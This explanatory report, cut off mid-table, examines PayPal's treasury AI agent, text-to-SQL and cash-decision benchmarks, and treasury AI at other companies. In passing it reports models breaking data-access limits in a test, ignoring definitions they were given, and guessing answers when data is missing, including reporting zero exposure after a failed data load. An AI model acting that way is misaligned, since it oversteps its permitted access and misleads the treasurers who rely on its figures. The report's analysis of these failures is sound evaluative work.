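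How the treasury's agent can fail depends largely on how it queries the data. If it uses Looker, its accuracy depends mainly on whether the treasury has defined its metrics well and whether the model picks the right one. If the model writes its own SQL against the data lake, it has to filter customer funds correctly in every query.

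## July to November 2026: the treasury agent in use and how it was reported

In 2025, PayPal's treasury department asked its staff which of their processes were most cumbersome and where AI could help most. Buchholz reports that many of the AI projects now in use there came from staff, but does not name the treasury conversational agent among them.

### The 2025 call for ideas

The whole company was looking for uses of AI at the time. Jamie Miller, then PayPal's chief financial and operating officer, said at a June 2025 event that PayPal looked for work with many manual steps, such as processing invoices or auditing expense receipts (Estrada, 2025, *Why Salesforce, PayPal, and Team Car Care leaders call AI agents*). At PayPal's first AI Summit in July 2025, the company's technology chief announced that employees would get wide access to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity (Das, 2025, *PayPal’s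 AI Summit 2025*).

Asking the staff is useful because they know which tasks waste their time, but they tend to name the tasks that annoy them, which aren't always the ones that take the most time. A report that takes one person three hours a week uses about 150 hours a year, and that person will mention it. A lookup that takes 20 people ten minutes a day uses more than 800 hours a year, but perhaps none of them would think of it as a process. A tool that answers questions about data would help most with small lookups like this.

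Kammy Tsang, PayPal's global head of cash management, told Buchholz that making employees "co-creators" raised morale and strengthened their sense of ownership. The claim is plausible, because people are more likely to use a tool they asked for, but it is a manager's impression.

Balcioglu divides the department's use of AI into two categories. One is self-service, in which employees use AI assistants for daily tasks such as reviewing documents. Self-service use spread without much planning, and the department now runs internal workshops where people share what works. The other is agentic AI, which connects to the treasury's own systems and to outside information sources.

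In practice, an assistant and an agent differ in who supplies the material. An employee who wants to know how PayPal could end a contract with a bank can give an assistant the contract and ask for the termination clauses. The employee then knows which document the answer came from and can look up the clause. An agent needs only the question and fetches the data itself, which is far more convenient, but the employee may not know which records it used or missed.

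### What the agent does

Buchholz says staff can, for example, ask the treasury conversational agent for exposure in a certain jurisdiction over a certain period or for the risk profile of the investment portfolio.

A question about "our exposure in Poland" over a quarter is ambiguous in two ways. "Exposure" could mean the company's deposits at Polish banks, its holdings of Polish government bonds or its open currency exposure to the złoty. A treasurer worried about a bank failure needs the deposits, and one worried about the exchange rate needs the złoty figure. The answer also depends on how the quarter is summarized. If a hypothetical company had $40 million at Polish banks at the end of July, $90 million at the end of August and $50 million at the end of September, its average month-end exposure was $60 million, its highest was $90 million and its latest was $50 million. Someone checking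 whether the company had exceeded a $75 million limit would need the highest figure, because the other two are below the limit.

A dashboard avoids part of this problem by charting all three months. It can also show several kinds of exposure side by side, so the user doesn't have to know in advance which one matters.

A portfolio's risk profile would normally include the borrowers' credit ratings, the securities' maturity dates, the largest holdings in any one issuer and the loss the portfolio would take if interest rates rose. PayPal's estimate of that loss fell sharply when it changed its method, so the agent has to use the current method and should tell the user what it is.

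A wrong answer in a chat misleads one person, who may notice the error after asking a follow-up question. A dashboard normally runs the same query every time someone opens it, so a missing filter can stay there for months and mislead colleagues who never saw the original request. But an analyst can check a dashboard once for everyone who uses it, whereas each new chat answer needs its own check. If PayPal reviews dashboards before staff share them, they may well be safer than chat answers.

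### Whether the agent takes actions

Balcioglu defines agentic AI as AI that connects to systems and information sources and "also instructs them, initiating actions and tasks". He gives the treasury conversational agent as an example, but the only uses of it that PayPal has made public are analytical.

The agent fits the definition only loosely. It presumably sends a query to a database, which is an instruction, and it creates a dashboard, which is a kind of action, but neither step moves money or changes a record of what PayPal owns or owes. The agent that PayPal is designing to open and close bank accounts would fit the definition much better.

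Whether the agent can send payments or only analyse data matters when something goes wrong. Suppose a subsidiary has less in its account than it must pay out by noon. An agent that only analyses data can report the shortfall, but an employee has to arrange the transfer and may notice if the agent has misread the balance before any money moves. An agent that could send payments might make the transfer itself, and the only safeguard would be whatever approval step PayPal had built in.

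The safest arrangement for a tool like this is read-only access, where the database and payment systems block any change the agent attempts. The agent could still give a wrong answer, but it couldn't make a payment. Read-only access would work for both of Buchholz's examples, as long as the agent could save its dashboards somewhere separate. Miller said in 2025 that finance chiefs need "the right checks, balances, and oversight" for AI agents, but PayPal hasn't described the checks on this one.

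### The awards

PayPal's treasury won two industry awards in 2026. The trade magazine Treasury Management International (TMI) named it Treasury Team of the Year, and Treasury Today named it overall winner of the Adam Smith Award for Best in Class Treasury Solution in The Americas. Treasury Today's *Adam Smith Awards 2026* (2026) lists PayPal among the winners at the London ceremony on 25 June, six days before the Deutsche Bank case study came out.

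Buchholz links both awards to the new infrastructure, the use of AI and the stablecoin pilot. So the agent may have helped PayPal win, but neither award is specifically for AI. Treasury Today introduced a separate prize this year for the best use of AI in corporate treasury, and Microsoft won it. The judges also commended the broadcaster SiriusXM, the charity Save the Children and a second Microsoft project. PayPal may not have entered that category, so the result is weak evidence of how good its agent is.

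The timing also makes the awards weak evidence about the agent. Treasury Today will open nominations for the 2027 awards in January. If it followed the same calendar in 2026, PayPal's entry was probably written early that year, when the agent might still have been a prototype. TMI may have decided even earlier. Financial IT's *FIS Receives Triple Recognition from IDC MarketScape, Chartis, and TMI* (2026) shows that the software company FIS had won two of TMI's 2026 awards by 13 February. If TMI picked its team of the year in the same round, it did so more than four months before Buchholz called the agent operational.

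J.P. Morgan almost certainly nominated PayPal for the Adam Smith Award. The bank says it nominated three of the four winners in the Americas category, counting highly commended companies, and it names three of those four as its clients: PayPal, L'Oréal Brazil and Alubar Metals Missouri. J.P. Morgan set up some of PayPal's client money accounts in 2023 and now advertises the win as a success for its own clients.

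Entries run to about 1,000 words, which leaves little room to describe a new AI tool alongside a four-year systems project and a billion-dollar stablecoin pilot. Treasury Today planned to publish in-depth case studies of all the winners in September, but neither the one on PayPal nor a detailed account from TMI seems to have appeared.

### From the case study to the November headline

The earliest public description of the agent appears to be the case study of 1 July. Tsang had spoken at a treasury conference a few months before, but EuroFinance's *Stablecoins, AI and the shape of treasury to come* (2026) quotes her on stablecoins and a speaker from Microsoft on AI. The agent may already have been running by then, but stablecoins were the natural subject for a speaker from PayPal, which has its own.

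Deutsche Bank, which published the case study, had recently won more business from PayPal. On 13 January, the bank announced that it would handle more of PayPal's payouts to merchants, start providing withdrawal and collection services in the United States, and support the company in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region (Deutsche Bank, 2026). The two have worked together since at least 2013, when the bank built a system that matches incoming European transfers to PayPal's customers. The case study ends with an account of the new business and with Balcioglu's praise for the bank's service.

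The agent very probably exists and does roughly what Buchholz describes, since Deutsche Bank would hardly invent a tool that its customer doesn't have. The sums in the article match PayPal's filings, but there is no comparable record for checking its claims about the agent. An article like this would also leave out failures and complaints, because a supplier has little reason to look for problems at an important customer.

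PYMNTS reported on the agent on 16 November, four and a half months after the case study, which it credits, so the two articles shouldn't count as independent confirmations. PYMNTS writes that PayPal "has deployed" the agent and gives no launch date in its summary, so a reader who sees only the article's date could easily assume the agent launched in November.

PYMNTS also describes the agent's work a little differently, saying that employees use it to analyse cash positions, currency exposure and financial risks. Buchholz's two examples don't mention cash positions, and "exposure in a certain jurisdiction" need not be about currency. PYMNTS is probably right anyway, since a tool that answers questions about treasury data would normally be able to report how much cash the company has.

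The $53 billion figure is easier to misread. PYMNTS writes of an agent "in treasury operations covering $53 billion", but the sum describes the operations and doesn't show how much of the money the agent handles. Buchholz never links the money to the agent. The case study gives the two amounts that add up to $53 billion as a measure of the department's responsibilities, well before it discusses AI.

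The headline, *PayPal Tracks $53 Billion in Treasury Cash With an AI Agent*, goes further than the summary. It suggests that the agent can see all the money, though not that it controls it. The agent may be able to see it all, because the treasury now gets nearly all its bank balances automatically. But PayPal would also have to give the agent access to the investment records and the customer funds, and it hasn't said whether it did. The total was also out of date by then, since PayPal had already reported $55.0 billion for the end of June.

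### What PayPal hasn't published

Most of what an outsider would need to judge the agent is missing. The table lists the main gaps and the nearest available facts.

| Not published | Nearest available fact |
|---|---|
| Start date | In operation by 1 July 2026 |
| Language model | PayPal announced wide staff access to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity in July 2025 |
| Number of users | One of the treasury's teams had around 20 people in 2024 |
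| Error rate | The "above 99%" accuracy figure is for cash positioning |
| Access rights | The published examples need only read access and a place to save dashboards |
| Cost | None |
| Time saved by the agent | The 1,700 hours a year come from the earlier systems project |

Of these gaps, the agent's access rights matter much more than its cost or the name of its model, because they determine whether the worst outcome is a wrong number on a screen or a wrong payment. The model's name would soon be out of date, and a company of PayPal's size can probably afford the agent whatever it costs.

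The time saved is hard to measure, even for PayPal. If 40 employees each ask the agent five questions a week, and each answer saves 15 minutes, the department saves 50 hours a week, or about 2,500 hours over 50 working weeks. But if employees spend ten of those minutes checking each answer, the saving falls to about 830 hours. PayPal would also need to know how long the same questions took before it had the agent. Kathy Brustad, the Microsoft speaker at the EuroFinance conference, said her company could demonstrate its savings only because it had recorded baseline figures first.

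How much employees need to check the agent's answers depends on its error rate. At those 200 questions a week, an agent that is right 99% of the time gives two wrong answers, and one that is right 90% of the time gives 20. Employees can't tell in advance which answers will be wrong, so at 90% they would have to check nearly every answer that matters and would lose much of the time the agent saved.

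## Tests of AI on database questions and cash decisions, 2025 to 2026

PayPal has not published a test of its treasury conversational agent, and no outsider seems to have tested it. But researchers have tested other AI systems on similar work, and their results suggest mistakes such an agent could make.

The agent has to retrieve the right figure, such as how many euros a subsidiary holds today. Someone then has to judge what to do with it, such as whether the subsidiary should pay a supplier now or wait. These are separate abilities, and both of Buchholz's example questions require only the first. Tests of judgment would matter more if staff started asking the agent for advice, or if PayPal let it make payments.

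### Scores on large business databases

Most tests of fetching data work the same way. A model receives a plain-language question and a description of a database, and writes an SQL query. A program then runs the query and checks its result against that of a human-written query.

BIRD, one of the most widely used tests, has 12,751 questions on 95 databases, and many of the questions include a hint that explains a business term. Spider 2.0 is harder. It has 632 problems from real business workflows, according to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field. The databases in one version have 812 columns on average, so much of the difficulty is in finding the right column.

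Google's Gemini-SQL2 led the BIRD benchmark in June 2026 with 80.04%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. The general-purpose models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 72.8% and 70.9%. On Spider 2.0-Lite, a version that tests only query writing, Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite* lists Claude Sonnet 5 at 50.6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 46.7%. Interfaze ranks its own model first, with 52.9%.

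By these numbers, an agent that wrote its own SQL for a large, messy database would get about half its answers wrong. The true error rate is probably lower, partly because the answer keys contain many errors.

### Errors in the answer keys

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, used an AI reviewer to look for faults in two benchmarks, and SQL experts made the final decisions. They found faults in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of about 500 questions, and in 62.8% of the 121 examples with public answers in Spider 2.0-Snow, another version of Spider 2.0.

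One of those questions asks for the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, which is in the Persian Gulf. The answer key swaps the two numbers, which puts the location in north-western Ukraine. A BIRD question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its answer key includes kindergarten.

A model that answers a flawed question correctly can be marked wrong. Jin and Zhu corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions and ran 16 systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, while another system fell nine places. The rankings on the original and corrected questions had a correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. A company that chose its software from the BIRD leaderboard could therefore have picked a less accurate product.

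Some of the faults are ambiguous questions, which don't always make a model lose a point. The Spider 2.0 team also updated its answers in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu had taken their copy, so the current version may have fewer errors.

Models do better on a version of BIRD Mini-Dev with corrected answers. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL...* reports scores in the mid-80s for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, apparently on this version. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) trained the open model Kimi K2.6 on about 2,500 corrected examples. It scored 91.37% with one attempt per question, at 3.5 cents per question. When it wrote 16 queries for each question and used the most common result, it scored 92.97%, at 56 cents per question.

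Thinking Machines reports that the model has passed the human experts' score of 92.96% on BIRD. The two are roughly level, since the model leads by 0.01 points and one question on the corrected test is worth 0.2 points. The human score also comes from a different set of BIRD questions, which BIRD's makers keep hidden, so outsiders can't check those answers for errors.

The human experts had the hints about business terms. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) cites figures from the original BIRD study showing that the experts scored 72.37% without those hints. Even people who knew SQL well got more than a quarter of the questions wrong when nobody told them what the company's terms meant.

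### Right results from wrong queries

An incorrect query can still return the correct result. Zhu and Choi examined queries that had earned a reward in a trial training run by returning the right result, and found that 32.8% were not equivalent to the correct query. In one example, a model had to calculate how much a customer spent on average per book order. Its query averaged the prices of individual books instead, and the result matched only because each order contained a single book.

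Such errors can surface later on a dashboard, once the data has changed. Suppose two entities have one bank account each, holding €30 million and €10 million, and a treasurer asks for the average cash per entity. A query that averages the accounts returns €20 million, which is right. The entity with €10 million then opens a second account and moves €4 million of its cash into it. The right answer is still €20 million, but the query now averages €30 million, €6 million and €4 million, and returns €13.3 million.

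An employee who checked the dashboard on its first day would have found nothing wrong with the number. To catch the error, someone would have to read the query or test it on made-up data in which an entity has several accounts.

### How much a semantic layer helps

Two companies that sell semantic layers have tested how much these shared definitions help. Rumiantsau and Fokeev of Cube, one of the two companies, gave three models 100 questions about an imaginary retailer and later excluded one question. Each model answered every question twice, first with only a description of the tables, then with both that description and a short document explaining the business terms and the quirks of the data.

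*Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) reports a smaller test for dbt Labs, with 11 questions about insurance data, each run 20 times. A model either wrote the SQL itself or chose from defined measures and let dbt's software write the query.

| Test | Model | Without definitions | With definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev | Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
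| Rumiantsau and Fokeev | GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |
| Ganz and Perigaud | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Ganz and Perigaud | GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.1% | 100.0% |

Definitions helped every model in both tests. The sellers stand to gain from that result, but both published their code, and the result fits the human scores on BIRD with and without hints.

The size of the benefit is harder to generalise. With definitions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 68.7% in Cube's test and 98.2% in dbt's, so the difference isn't due to the model. Many of Cube's questions were hard, and its document only gave the model guidance, whereas dbt's software wrote the query once the model had chosen the measures. The dbt test also favoured dbt's product, because the original semantic layer couldn't answer three of the 11 questions and Ganz and Perigaud had an AI model extend it until it covered all of them.

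The dbt result therefore shows only how well a semantic layer handles questions its builders expected, and the same is true of PayPal's figure of almost 100%.

The mistakes that models made without Cube's document could easily happen in a treasury. The retailer's stock table has a row for each product, shop and day. When asked how much was in stock, models often added up all the days and got a figure about 1,000 times too high. Bank balances have the same structure. If an account holds $10 million on every day of a 30-day month, adding up the daily balances gives $300 million. A treasurer would probably notice that, but might miss a query that counted one extra day for a few accounts.

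Models also misread dates. The retailer's data ended in 2009, but the models took "last quarter" to mean the quarter before the current date and found no sales. The document fixed this by giving the date to count from.

With the document added, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly answered 22 questions it had previously got wrong, but got five wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Models can also ignore a definition they are given. Thinking Machines traced 24.2% of failures in a trial analysis to this. In one case, the prompt defined "sodium-free" as zero sodium, but the model counted everything below 5, which resembles the usual rule for food labels. A treasury runs a similar risk if its own definition of "liquidity" differs from the textbook one.

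Ganz and Perigaud argue that how a system fails matters as much as how often it fails. A model that writes its own SQL tends to fail by returning a plausible but wrong number, while a semantic layer tends to return an error message. This is an advantage, but their claim that the semantic layer "never silently returns wrong data" is too strong, because a model can still pick the wrong measure, for example by confusing total balance with available cash.

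Definitions also don't control who may see the data. In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) tested this with 100 questions about car dealers, allowing some users to see only their own region or dealership. With exact definitions but no access rules, the system broke those limits on 35 to 47% of questions. Pillai then added a program that checked each query and sent it back if it broke a rule. The violations fell to zero with all four models, but the models had to process about five times as much text as with plain SQL writing.

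Pillai used the same checks to enforce the rules and to score the results, so a score of zero is less impressive than it looks. Still, a treasury that wants to hide bank balances from other departments should enforce that limit in software, because a model may not always follow it. The checks helped less with judgment, and even the strongest model sometimes failed to refuse a question about an undefined metric.

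### Three cash decisions

Banks send each other large payments through systems that settle each one immediately. A bank's cash manager wants to pay on time but also has to keep money ready for urgent payments, and holding more money costs more. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), Iñaki Aldasoro of the Bank for International Settlements and Ajit Desai of the Bank of Canada gave ChatGPT's o3 model three simplified versions of this problem.

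In the simplest case, the manager has $10 on hand and two $1 payments to send, but an urgent $10 payment might come up in the next period. The model recommended delaying both small payments in all ten runs. It gave the same answer when Aldasoro and Desai restated the amounts in thousands, millions or billions of dollars.

Its decisions also changed little with the odds. It delayed the small payments in all ten runs when the chance of the urgent payment was only 0.5%, and in seven of ten when it was 0.1%. Aldasoro and Desai take this as evidence of a consistent preference for caution, but it could also be a weakness. At 0.1%, waiting makes sense only if missing the urgent payment would cost at least 1,000 times as much as delaying the small ones. The scenario gives neither cost, so it has no clear right answer at those odds.

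The next case adds money coming in. The manager has $10 and has to send payments of $1 and $2. There is a 90% chance of receiving $2 in the same period, and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the next. The model recommended sending the $1 and holding the $2. If the two chances are independent, the options compare as follows:

| Sent now | Chance of being short for the urgent payment | Size of the shortfall |
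|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | None |
| $1 | 5% | $1 |
| $2 | 5% | $2 |
| $3 | 50% | $1, or $3 if the expected $2 doesn't arrive |

Sending the $2 payment would have carried the same 5% risk as sending the $1 payment and cleared twice as much money, though any shortfall would have been larger. Aldasoro and Desai call the model's choice "not fully optimal". Sending neither payment would have avoided the risk.

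In the last case, the manager must decide how much money to set aside at the start of the day, at a cost of 1.5%. A $5 payment is due in the first period, and there is a 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the second. In each period there is also a 99% chance of receiving $5. Any payment still unpaid at the end must be made with money borrowed at a higher rate.

The model recommended setting aside $5, which costs 7.5 cents, whereas $10 would cost 15 cents. That is a good answer, but the reasoning behind it contains a mistake. According to Aldasoro and Desai's summary, the model put the chance of having to borrow at 0.00045, or 0.045%, after considering the case in which both incoming payments fail. One failure is enough to leave the manager $5 short if the urgent payment comes up. The chance of at least one failure together with an urgent payment is:

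0.9 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 1.8%

This is about 40 times the model's figure. The error didn't change the answer here, because setting aside $10 would be cheaper only if a shortfall cost more than $4. With a larger penalty, the same error could have led to bad advice, and a treasurer who read only the recommendation would have had no reason to doubt it.

The model gave its usual answer in nine of ten runs of the case with incoming money and eight of ten runs of the last case. Its other answers were more cautious, so the variation wasn't alarming, but two employees asking the same question could have received different advice.

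Aldasoro and Desai also had ChatGPT's agent mode complete an online form of multiple-choice questions about cash management. Some questions described suspicious orders, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sends between $1 million and $5 million. The agent tended to ask for human help with these.

These cases leave out most of the difficult parts of the job. Each prompt gave all the relevant facts in a few sentences, including exact probabilities. A real cash manager first has to gather the balances, estimate incoming cash and know which money a subsidiary can't use. The experiments therefore show that a model can handle the basic trade-off once someone has done that work.

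Aldasoro and Desai's conclusions became more modest over time. In the working paper, they wrote that the agent "closely replicates" prudent practice and that routine tasks "could be automated". In the later version for the *Journal of Financial Market Infrastructures*, they wrote that its recommendations were "broadly consistent" with prudent practice and that general-purpose models "may assist" routine decisions. The newer wording fits the evidence better. In a policy brief on the same experiments, they recommended starting with low-risk work, such as non-urgent payments, and keeping people in charge of decisions.

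### Running a simulated lender for 11 years

A treasurer's decisions also affect later ones, which a test made of separate questions can't measure. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces EnterpriseArena, a simulation in which an agent runs the finances of a consumer lender for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers.

Each month, the agent can look up information and then take one action: close the books to get accurate accounts, try to raise money, or do nothing. New money takes one to six months to arrive, so an agent that waits until the cash is nearly gone will probably be too late. If the cash balance falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

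The company survived to the end in only 16% of the runs by 11 AI models. It never survived under five of the models, including GPT-5.4. It survived in 20% of runs under Claude Haiku 4.5 and three others, 50% under Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 80% under the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. Two experienced finance professionals also ran the company, and it survived under both. Their average final score was $152.2 million, compared with $78.8 million for Qwen3.5-9B.

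Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy turned bad. The professionals had built up cash during the first 20 months, and they closed the books in 94.3% of all months. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99.1% of months and ran out of money after 43 months on average. The largest Qwen model made many forecasts but never closed the books, so it planned without accurate accounts.

Han and colleagues conclude that larger models don't reliably do better, since Qwen3.5-9B beat a version more than 40 times its size. The evidence is weak because most models had only five runs, and a difference between four survivals and one can easily arise by chance. Gemini's 50% survival rate seems to come from only two runs, because its average score and spread match one run at zero and one at about $52 million.

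The survival rates are also out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because Han and colleagues' results stop at GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026. Newer models are still worth testing for the failed agents' behaviour, because an agent that keeps forecasting from old accounts would be dangerous in any treasury that relied on its plans.

### Guessing when the answer is missing

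Newer models still differ greatly in how readily they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly.

In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

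The 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. If a model with this rate answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to about 12 of the other 20 and decline to answer about eight.

The test also measures recall from training data. That data can't include current balances, such as PayPal's cash in Frankfurt today, so a working treasury agent gets them from a database. It therefore has much less need to guess, and these rates can't be used to predict how often it would be wrong.

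The tendency to guess could still matter when the lookup fails. If a treasurer asks for the company's exposure to the Polish złoty and the query returns no rows because the previous night's data didn't load, the agent should say that the data is missing. A model that tends to guess might instead report an exposure of zero, and the treasurer might then decide not to hedge. PayPal could test for this by deliberately removing some data and checking the agent's reply.

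### Why small error rates add up

Even a low error rate becomes a problem when a report combines many answers. Suppose an agent is right 98% of the time, and an employee uses it to fill in a report with 20 figures. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About one report in three would contain at least one wrong figure. The result changes quickly with the accuracy of each answer:

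| Accuracy per answer | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

For 95% of reports to be free of errors, the agent would have to be correct about 99.74% of the time. None of the query-writing tests shows this level of accuracy on a wide range of questions. BIRD has enough questions to measure accuracy that high, but its answer keys contain too many errors and the models score far lower. GPT-5.3 Codex got 100% with dbt's semantic layer, but on only 11 different questions.

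In practice, errors are often not independent. An agent with 98% accuracy would get 40 of the 2,000 figures in 100 such reports wrong. If the errors were independent, they would affect about 33 reports, most with a single wrong figure. But if a faulty filter spoiled all 20 figures in a report, the 40 errors would affect only two reports. An employee who checked three figures per report against the bank statements would catch both of those reports, but would have only a 15% chance of catching a report with one wrong figure.

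## Treasury AI at other companies in 2026 and its effect on staff

Most companies still want a person to check an AI tool's output before any money moves. Finance departments took up generative AI quickly but have been "far more cautious about letting AI act on its own", according to PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026). PayPal's treasury conversational agent fits that pattern, since its published uses are all analytical. Treasury tools at other companies mostly fit it too, though some have functions that PayPal's agent apparently lacks, such as monitoring the news.

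### Microsoft's QIRO

Microsoft's treasury uses an agent called QIRO to look for events that could cost the company money. According to Microsoft's *Treasury Intelligence Agent*, QIRO reads market, geopolitical and financial news alongside internal data. It works out which of Microsoft's exposures an event affects and recommends a response suited to the reader's role. Microsoft took three months to launch it.

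Suppose a government suddenly stops foreign companies from taking money out of the country. A treasurer would normally have to notice the news, then ask colleagues which subsidiaries have accounts there and how much local customers owe. An agent that monitors the news could match the country to the company's records and report that it has $30 million in two local banks and $12 million in unpaid invoices. PayPal's agent could probably produce the same figures, but only if somebody asked for them.

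Unlike a question-answering tool, a tool that watches for events can miss one without staff noticing. Suppose it reads 1,000 news stories a day, of which five matter to the company. If it catches four of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, treasury staff get about 24 alerts, 20 of them false. They can dismiss the false alarms, but they won't know about the missed story unless they also read the news themselves. Microsoft's descriptions of QIRO give the hours saved but not the rates of missed events or false alarms.

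Jayna Bundy, Microsoft's treasurer, described a tool that is probably QIRO at Sibos, a banking conference, in 2025. Treasury Today's *Microsoft talks agentic AI use case and optimisation tips* (2026) doesn't name the tool, but her description closely matches QIRO. Microsoft classifies news as low, medium or high risk, and the tool can recommend ways to reduce a currency exposure, for example in Argentina, before Bundy has contacted the whole team. It can also look into a payment's status or suggest moving money between accounts to avoid an overdraft. Bundy said that treasurers "will still make the ultimate decisions".

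QIRO gives advice, which none of PayPal's published examples do. Advice is harder to check than a balance, because a sensible recommendation can rest on faulty reasoning, as one did in Aldasoro and Desai's tests.

Microsoft expects QIRO to save 8,000 hours a year, or nearly four full-time jobs. That is more than four times the 1,700 hours PayPal reported saving by standardising its cash positioning, but Microsoft's figure is a forecast. Hours saved are also an odd measure for QIRO, because its most valuable function may be warning the treasury about a failing bank that nobody was watching, which would save no staff time.

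Elsewhere in Microsoft's finance department, an AI agent already handles more than 60,000 customer emails a month about payments and invoices and resolves 55% of them by itself, according to the company's *Credit & Cash Collection*. Microsoft says this frees 36,000 hours a year, or about five and a half minutes per resolved email. Mistakes here usually do little harm, because a customer who gets the wrong invoice will write again.

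Microsoft also uses an agent to automate 3,500 complex credit reviews a year that its older scoring system couldn't settle. A bad decision on one of those could cost far more than a bad email, so the low cost of mistakes can't be the whole explanation. Microsoft doesn't explain how much of the final decision it leaves to a person.

### Bank of America's tools for its clients

Companies can also get treasury AI from their banks. Bank of America offers CashPro Chat as part of CashPro, its platform for managing companies' payments, deposits and loans. CashPro Chat is probably the closest of these tools to PayPal's agent. Clients use it to look up account information, track transactions and get help with problems. According to Bank of America's *BofA’s AI-Driven CashPro Chat and Transaction Search Capabilities Reach Record Usage* (2025), nearly 70% of corporate clients use CashPro Chat.

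That number is high partly because clients don't have to build anything. But a bank's tool has the most data on accounts at that bank, so its totals may leave out cash held elsewhere. PayPal uses several banks, so it has a good reason to build its own tool.

Unlike PayPal, a bank has data on other companies. On 28 September 2026, Bank of America announced Payments Insights, which analyses a client's payment efficiency, cross-border flows and working capital (roughly, the money tied up in day-to-day business) and compares them with those of similar companies. The tool is part of a suite that also forecasts cash and scores clients' protection against fraud, according to Estrada (2026), in *Bank of America wants AI to do treasury's grunt work*.

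A company that pays its suppliers after 30 days will look worse at holding on to cash than peers that wait 60, but it may be getting a discount for paying early. The dashboard can show the difference, but someone who knows the contracts has to decide whether it is a problem.

People still approve the payments. Bank of America says in *CashPro App Usage Rises 20% as Clients Approve $38,000 in Payments* (2026) that its clients approve $38,000 every second in the mobile app, which is about $3.3 billion a day if the figure is an average around the clock.

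Bank of America also has a question-answering tool for employees, Ask GPS, which it built on more than 3,200 internal documents, including product guides and term sheets (*BofA's New GenAI Assistant Transforms Global Payments Solutions*, 2025). Staff use it to answer questions from over 40,000 business clients. It works with text, so an employee can check an answer against a paragraph in a product guide. PayPal's agent works with figures that may change every hour, and checking those means going back to the database or the bank.

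### The agents of PwC and OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 May that it was working with the accounting and consulting firm PwC to build agents for most of the work of a finance department, including treasury. They are starting with procurement (buying goods and services) in OpenAI's finance department. Tax and closing the books will come later, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI to Test Agentic AI Finance Tools In-House With PwC’s Help*.

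Neither PwC's nor OpenAI's announcement describes a finished treasury agent, though the headline *PwC, OpenAI Prep AI Treasury Agents* (Crosdale, 2026) makes the work sound further along. OpenAI says it uses ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex to support its own treasury's work, but its published results come from other areas. It processed five times as many contracts with a team of the same size, and it used a tool called IR-GPT to help manage more than 200 investor interactions during a fundraising round.

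PwC (2026) describes one example of the companies' plans, a procurement agent that answers questions about purchasing policy, creates purchase requests and records deliveries. Such agents connect to a company's systems through the Model Context Protocol, which PayPal also uses for its company-wide data tool. They would read company records, as PayPal's agent does, but would also write to them.

People are supposed to supervise the AI. Crosdale writes that PwC's employees will do this, but PwC assigns the job to finance professionals generally and says that finance teams "remain accountable for judgment, controls, and outcomes". PwC's version makes more sense for a treasury, which is responsible for its own payments even if it hires advisers.

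Supervision only helps if the supervisors catch the errors. Crosdale mentions a report containing AI-generated falsehoods that Deloitte in Australia delivered to a government department. Any review Deloitte did before sending the report failed to catch them.

In a smaller project, the commodity trader Centalion already uses an AI agent for some of the paperwork on bank guarantees, in which a bank promises to pay if the company doesn't. The agent checks how much room is left on a credit facility and copies data from one system to another, which an employee would normally have to do. PYMNTS's *AI Agent Cuts Centalion’s Trade Finance Amendment Time 80%* (2026) reports that changes to existing documents now take 80% less time. If a change used to take 50 minutes, it would now take ten. That would save about 670 hours a year for a company that makes 1,000 changes, and 67 hours for one that makes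 100.

### How many treasuries use AI

Survey estimates of AI use in treasury and finance teams vary widely. In its November article on PayPal, PYMNTS reported that the share of finance teams using generative AI for cash flow management had risen from 16% to 80%. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *Tech in corporate treasury* (2026) found that just over half of treasuries use AI for its most popular purpose or plan to within a year.

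PYMNTS Intelligence, the research arm of PYMNTS, has published other figures that don't agree with each other either. It found that 86.7% of chief financial officers (CFOs) used generative AI for capital management, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *CFOs Take Control of Enterprise Gen AI* (2026). But PYMNTS Intelligence (2025) reported that 45% used AI to monitor working capital and cash flows. The surveys compare as follows:

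| Survey | Who answered | Date | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
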